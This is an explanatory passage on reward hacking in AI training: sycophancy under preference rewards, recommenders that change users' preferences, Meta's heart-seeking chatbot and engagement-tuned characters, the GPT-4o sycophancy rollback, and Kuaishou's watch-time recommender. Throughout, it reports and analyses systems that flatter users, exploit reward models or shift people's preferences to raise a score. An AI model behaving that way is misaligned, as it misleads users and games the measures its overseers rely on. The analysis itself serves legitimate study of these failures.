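The rewards come from raters' choices between pairs of answers. If the reward model can fit these choices exactly, it gives agreement a higher average reward than correction when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive. The type of answer with the higher average reward can differ from the type raters usually prefer. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average log-odds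 are about −0.09, so the reward model gives correction the higher average reward.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

Researchers tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took questions with known answers, added a mistaken suggestion or an unfounded challenge from the user, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake for each prompt. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of these prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of many answers, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Optimising for a reward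 model's score can therefore make a chatbot more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others. The researchers chose prompts that contained mistakes, so the 30–40% figure does not apply to ordinary conversations.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the Great Wall example, with a strength of 1, a penalty of about 1.76 brings agreement back to 30%. They prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the original, the one trained with this penalty has the smallest KL divergence from the model that ordinary training would produce.

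The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what was already there. It also requires developers to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement with them reliably, even when the agreement is only implied. The detector is another proxy, so training may produce answers that encourage a false belief without triggering the detector. Papadatos and Freedman found earlier that penalising agreement reduces sycophancy, but nobody has yet shown that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

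### Raising the score by changing the person

A system can also get a better score by changing what people like. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Bob, who doesn't want conspiracy videos in his feed. Showing him one scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and after that each one scores 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that plans three videos ahead will show him conspiracy videos, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

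Every score is accurate when the system receives it, so a better survey of Bob's current preferences would not solve the problem. Someone has to decide which of his preferences should count, and each answer has drawbacks:

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Later approval can outweigh his original objection |
| Bob's at the end | The system can change him in any way that leaves him easier to please |
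| Bob's at the start | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system tries to keep him one |
| Those he would have had without the system | The system can't help him develop better preferences than he would have reached alone |
| All the preferences he could come to have | Often the only policy that none of them rejects is to do nothing |

A system that optimises for someone's original preferences can still change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to write, but once he lives as a poet he hates it. The assistant will keep pushing him to write because it is still acting on his original preference to be a poet.

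We can't tell from a record of Bob's reactions which changes in his preferences were legitimate. In the original case, it may seem obvious that his earlier self should decide. If the feed instead showed him piano lessons, which he disliked at first and later loved, many of us would side with his later self, even though the numbers could be exactly the same. Favouring the reflective self over the impulsive one doesn't settle the question either, since Bob may have thought carefully both times.

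Designers could make the system plan less far ahead, so that it has no time to benefit from changing Bob. Carroll and colleagues find that this removes some kinds of influence but encourages others. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the feed less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

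### When a proxy still helps

Proxies often work well under mild optimisation. The best-scoring of 1,000 videos was worth 2.3 more than a random one, and the feed's total value rose from 18.8 to 20 before it fell. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty on drift can raise value without limit if value and error are light-tailed and independent, and value has no upper limit. A proxy is therefore safest when its errors are modest and unrelated to value, the system stays close to cases someone has checked, and nobody gains much from gaming it. If the proxy leaves features out, it should count the ones where improvement currently matters most.

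The simplest precaution is to stop optimising early, but developers need some idea of when. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the best stopping point depends on the amount of preference data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger model in place of human raters. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish.

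In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the safe amount of drift also grows with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the number of comparisons raises the permitted KL divergence by only about 0.7. Like Gao and colleagues' experiment, the theory covers the gap between a small model and a large one, but not any gap between the large model and what people want.

Another approach is to watch for signs that the system is exploiting the reward model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), GPT-4 judged the results to be better when training stopped once a detector found such signs than when a standard penalty on drift was used. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) warns that stopping early can also lose real improvements.

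RLHF typically penalises drift, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The system maximises its reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping early, because the true score at a given amount of drift was about the same with or without the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that the system still optimises the wrong measure, only over a smaller range. It notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models has succeeded without the penalty. But one of its two examples used fixed rules to assign rewards, so this is weak evidence about models of human taste.

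Developers can also let the system drift in stages, by periodically switching to a more recent version of the model as the reference for measuring drift. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this worked better than using a weaker penalty on drift throughout or weakening the penalty over time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of over-optimisation in systems trained directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, and correcting for the length of answers did not eliminate it.

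Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding omitted features fixed or updating the proxy as conditions change. In their feed, keeping diversity and well-being at 6.4 would prevent the loss but also any improvement, so the total would stay at 18.8. Updating works better if the designers switch targets once revenue and engagement quality reach 5. But to know when to switch, the designers need some idea of how well-being compares with revenue, and they left well-being out because it was hard to measure.

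Refreshing the measure with new human judgments can correct errors that appear only after the system has changed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. A chatbot trained against a fixed version could keep apologising, so the paper proposes letting the reward model adapt as the chatbot changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that if training is split into rounds, each with a new reward model, the benefit should grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They did not test this, and extra rounds would not reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

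New judgments help less if the system has already changed the people who give them. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will say in the next survey that he is happy with his feed, and the new reward model will learn to reward showing him more of the same.

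## Systems trained on users' reactions

Meta, OpenAI and Kuaishou have all published accounts of systems they trained on users' reactions. Such a system can fail because its reward model mispredicts how people will react, or because people react as predicted but their reactions are a poor guide to how much the reply or video helped them. The two failures have different remedies, so it matters which one happened in each case.

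### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of the chatbot to earn more of these hearts. They chose hearts over other reactions, such as thumbs up, the mood of the user's next message, or whether the user came back the next day, because they wanted a signal that was clearly positive, common enough to learn from, and linked to long-term satisfaction.

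For evidence of that link, they looked at who was still using the chatbot in the second week. After they adjusted for factors such as the number of prompts people sent on their first day, a rise of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying. The odds were 5% higher for a similar rise in thumbs up and 7% lower for one in thumbs down.

But only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, so 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate. The training later raised that rate from 0.1% to at most 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a rise of that size would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Hearts may also not cause people to stay, since people who already enjoy the chatbot probably give more hearts and stay longer.

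The reward model was trained on a million conversations, a tenth of which had a heart reaction. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, but it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots. All had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on hearts varied:

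| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | about 1,280 (+28%) |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller rise in hearts is uncertain, with a margin of error running from under 1% to almost 19%. The larger one is clear.

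Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model and have no fixed zero. If the scores are still on that model's original scale, a gap of 0.25 means that expert annotators would choose the original chatbot's reply over the most heart-seeking one's about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest loss.

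The chatbot had also learned to sign off with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart to a friendly message at the end of a chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

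The goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% rise in hearts. If a "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, raising its share of replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rise probably came from a more cheerful tone, and the rise was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The hearts don't show whether a person with a relationship problem needed cheerfulness.

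Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a reply for hearts only if it also scores well on helpfulness. That should prevent pointless goodbyes, but it would do less to prevent flattery that the helpfulness annotators also like.

### Version 12

Meta also runs AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024. The researchers define their goal as engagement and measure it in two ways. *Breadth* is how regularly the average user is active, and *depth* is the average amount of activity among people who are active at all.

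Depth can mislead when reported alone. Suppose ten people each send 10 messages a week and ten others each send 50. If the first ten leave, depth, the average per person, rises from 30 to 50 although nobody is sending more. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

Engagement is a statistic about users, so it can't directly score a single reply during training. Nie and colleagues therefore had trained annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, and fitted reward models to their choices. Before each release, they calculated a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's. After the launch, they tested each version on randomly chosen users for a week:

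| Version | Win rate, users' chats | Win rate, internal chats | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

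Version 12 had the highest win rate on users' chats but the worst result for depth. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed it towards replies the reward model could not judge reliably, the same failure Gao and colleagues produced in their experiments. Nie's team now aims for win rates of about 60% and treats 65% as the limit.

They say later versions kept to this limit, but version 14 exceeded it, at 68.1%, and had the largest rise in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded it. A strict limit would therefore have blocked two of the most successful versions. The difference between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Any such rule is tentative because it would be based on only one failure.

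The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to late September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices in live chats from the next three months only 50% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. Adding new data brought accuracy on the newest chats back up to 63–67%.

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether users would give a thumbs up. The predictions rose from version 7 to version 12, so they would not have warned anyone about version 12. The report gives four reasons why such predictions mislead:

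- Users rarely give a thumbs up to a clarifying question. They wait for the final answer, so the model learns to favour long answers over questions.
- Users often react at the end of a chat, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the model learns to favour flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and requests for images. The model can predict reactions by recognising the type of chat without judging the reply.
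- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the reaction, so the model may give a reply credit for what came before it.

Meta therefore uses these predictions to help select training examples, but not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

Removing a bias from the reward model may not stop the chatbot from showing it. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

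The live tests revealed the problem with version 12 because engagement fell. A version that kept people chatting by making it harder to stop would have passed the same tests. As in the two-selves model, we can't tell whether version 13's 19.4% rise in depth came from more gripping chats or more valuable ones. Nie and colleagues also monitored safety, unnecessary refusals and a preachy tone, but none of these shows whether users were glad they spent the extra time.

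### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

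Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Some invented figures show how that can happen. Suppose the primary reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 1 point, while thumbs favour the flattering reply by 3. If thumbs get 15% of the total weight and the primary reward gets 85%, the honest reply still leads by

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.4.

If a second change moves another 15% of the weight to a signal with the same bias, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. Either change would look harmless on its own. OpenAI has not published the actual weights, so we don't know how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

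Before the launch, standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not call it sycophantic. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and launched the model.

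The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The testers, by contrast, could draw on their partly tacit sense of how a good assistant talks, which nobody had turned into a score.

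The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes how users then objected. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended and changed its standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident.

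In that statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it promised to test for sycophancy before release, let some volunteers try new versions early, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said that problems with a model's personality could now block a launch even when the quantitative results are good. That last promise addresses the April decision most directly, because better tests would not have helped if the company still let favourable results outweigh its testers' judgement.

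### Where does the sycophancy come from?

Research from late 2026 suggests that chatbots become sycophantic only partly because people reward them for it. Such rewards are a common explanation for sycophancy, and OpenAI's account fits it.

Developers usually train a language model on a huge amount of text, then on examples of good answers, and then on people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage, using three measures of sycophancy. After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later rise came after preference training, when one model was trained on tasks with checkable answers and its rate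 of agreeing with users' opinions went from 82% to 94%.

People's preferences may still be partly responsible. Developers often take example answers from existing models, as OpenAI says it does, and those models may have learned to flatter from earlier preference training. However, Yang and colleagues' results suggest that fixing the preference stage alone won't be enough.

The answer also depends on what we count as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models trained only on text leaned towards an answer that someone suggested in the question, and more so when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their own answer when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with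 further training changed its answer more often after this objection. Yang and colleagues found that models trained only on text changed their answers readily, but their test included objections with arguments and citations.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined whether people prefer agreeable replies, using three collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of replies, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28% of cases and less agreeable in 20%. The rest were ties. Agreeing was often right because the user's claim was valid. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23 percentage points, while annotators in a project designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured disagreement. An apparently general human preference for flattery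 may therefore depend on who is judging and what they think their task is.

Sycophancy can also increase without any training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI likewise reported that ChatGPT's memory of its users sometimes made sycophancy worse.

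These studies are compatible with OpenAI's explanation. They show that a model can be sycophantic before anyone trains it on preferences, but OpenAI has to explain why one version of GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than the one before. A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could have caused that change even if most of the tendency was already there. This would also fit the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which preference training increases agreement under some conditions and reduces it under others.

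### Rewarding watch time directly

The OneRec Team's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender for Kuaishou's video apps, which have 400 million daily users. The previous version learned from a reward model, but the new one relies less on such a model and learns from what viewers do. The team argues that this makes the reward harder to exploit, because the feedback directly reflects real preferences.

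For each video, the system compares how long a viewer watched with how long she watched earlier videos of similar length. Suppose the woman on the train leaves the three-minute bridge film after one minute, but she left 90% of the earlier videos of about that length even sooner. The bridge film then scores about 90%. Videos in the top quarter of scores get a reward of 1, videos that viewers mark as disliked get −1, and all others get 0. Like the baseline in the YouTube Shorts model, the comparison reduces the distortion from a video's length.

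The argument holds for one of the two kinds of failure. If Meta could have trained version 12 on real engagement, the version could not have exploited errors in a model of what annotators find engaging. But removing the reward model would not have solved the problem with the hearts, because users really did give more of them. It also would not show Kuaishou whether the woman was watching the bridge film or looking for her ticket while it played.

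The team tested both kinds of reward against the old recommender. On the main app, the version trained directly on viewers' behaviour raised the time people spent in the app by 0.30%, and the version trained with a reward model raised it by 0.27%. The reward-model version also raised comments by 15.5% and shares by 12%, compared with 0.9% and 0.8% for the other version. The team explains that its reward model combined several goals, while the direct reward came mainly from watch time. The comparison therefore shows that each version got more of what it was rewarded for, but not that either was harder to exploit.

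To find exploitation, we would need a measure that could get worse while the reward improved. Time in the app, the team's most important measure, is a poor candidate. It would fall if a feed annoyed people enough to make them leave, but a feed that kept tired viewers from putting the phone down would raise both watch time and time in the app.

Other measures did reveal drawbacks. In an early test that used only videos chosen by Kuaishou's older system, watch time rose by 1.1% but comments fell by 5%. After the team added videos chosen by the new recommender, comments rose instead. In a later test, the new recommender handled all requests from 1% of users. Likes and comments rose, but views of "cold-start" videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on a lighter version. A measure called cluster density rose by 12% and 8% respectively, which probably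 means recommendations had become more alike. The team calls these trends concerning. Watch time alone would not have revealed them, at least not within the test. If new creators give up, viewers could eventually have less to choose from.

### Who noticed the gap?

| System | Act that counted | What it was taken to mean | What exposed a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI assistant | A heart on a reply | The user is satisfied | Researchers read the replies |
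| Meta's AI characters | Annotators' choice of the more engaging reply | Users will engage more | A live test of engagement |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs up or down | The answer was good or bad | Testers had doubts, then users complained |
| OneRec-V2 | Watching longer than usual for a video of that length | The viewer likes the video | Measures of new and similar videos |

Meta's AI characters were the only case in which the company's main measure of success revealed the problem, because the act Meta used in training was different from the result it wanted. In the other cases, the numbers the companies most wanted to raise had gone up, and the warning came from elsewhere. OpenAI had part of that warning before the launch, but it had no rule that gave the warning enough weight.

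One way to get an earlier warning is to check whether an act still predicts a good outcome after adjusting for how much people were shown. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) did this at Pinterest, where people browse and save images. It examined what occasional users did on a given day before becoming regulars. Clicks and light browsing across many topics at first seemed to be good signs, but both became bad signs when the researchers divided each user's activity by the number of images shown and compared the result with that user's normal rate. Saving images and exploring a topic in depth remained good signs.

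Kuaishou might use the same check to test whether long watch time predicts that viewers come back, or only that they have seen a lot of videos. But people also come back out of habit, which this check would not detect.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose that companies offer an optional mode trained and tested on outcomes after the conversation, such as regret, clearer thinking and progress towards a person's own goals. If someone gives a thumbs up to a chatbot's encouragement to quit his job and regrets quitting three months later, none of the reactions in the table would record that regret.

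Such outcomes are hard to train on because they are rare and slow to appear, and because it is hard to tell which of a hundred replies contributed to them. OpenAI faces the same difficulty with its promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A company could still use these outcomes to choose between two versions of a chatbot, by randomly assigning users to each version and asking both groups some months later how their decisions had turned out.
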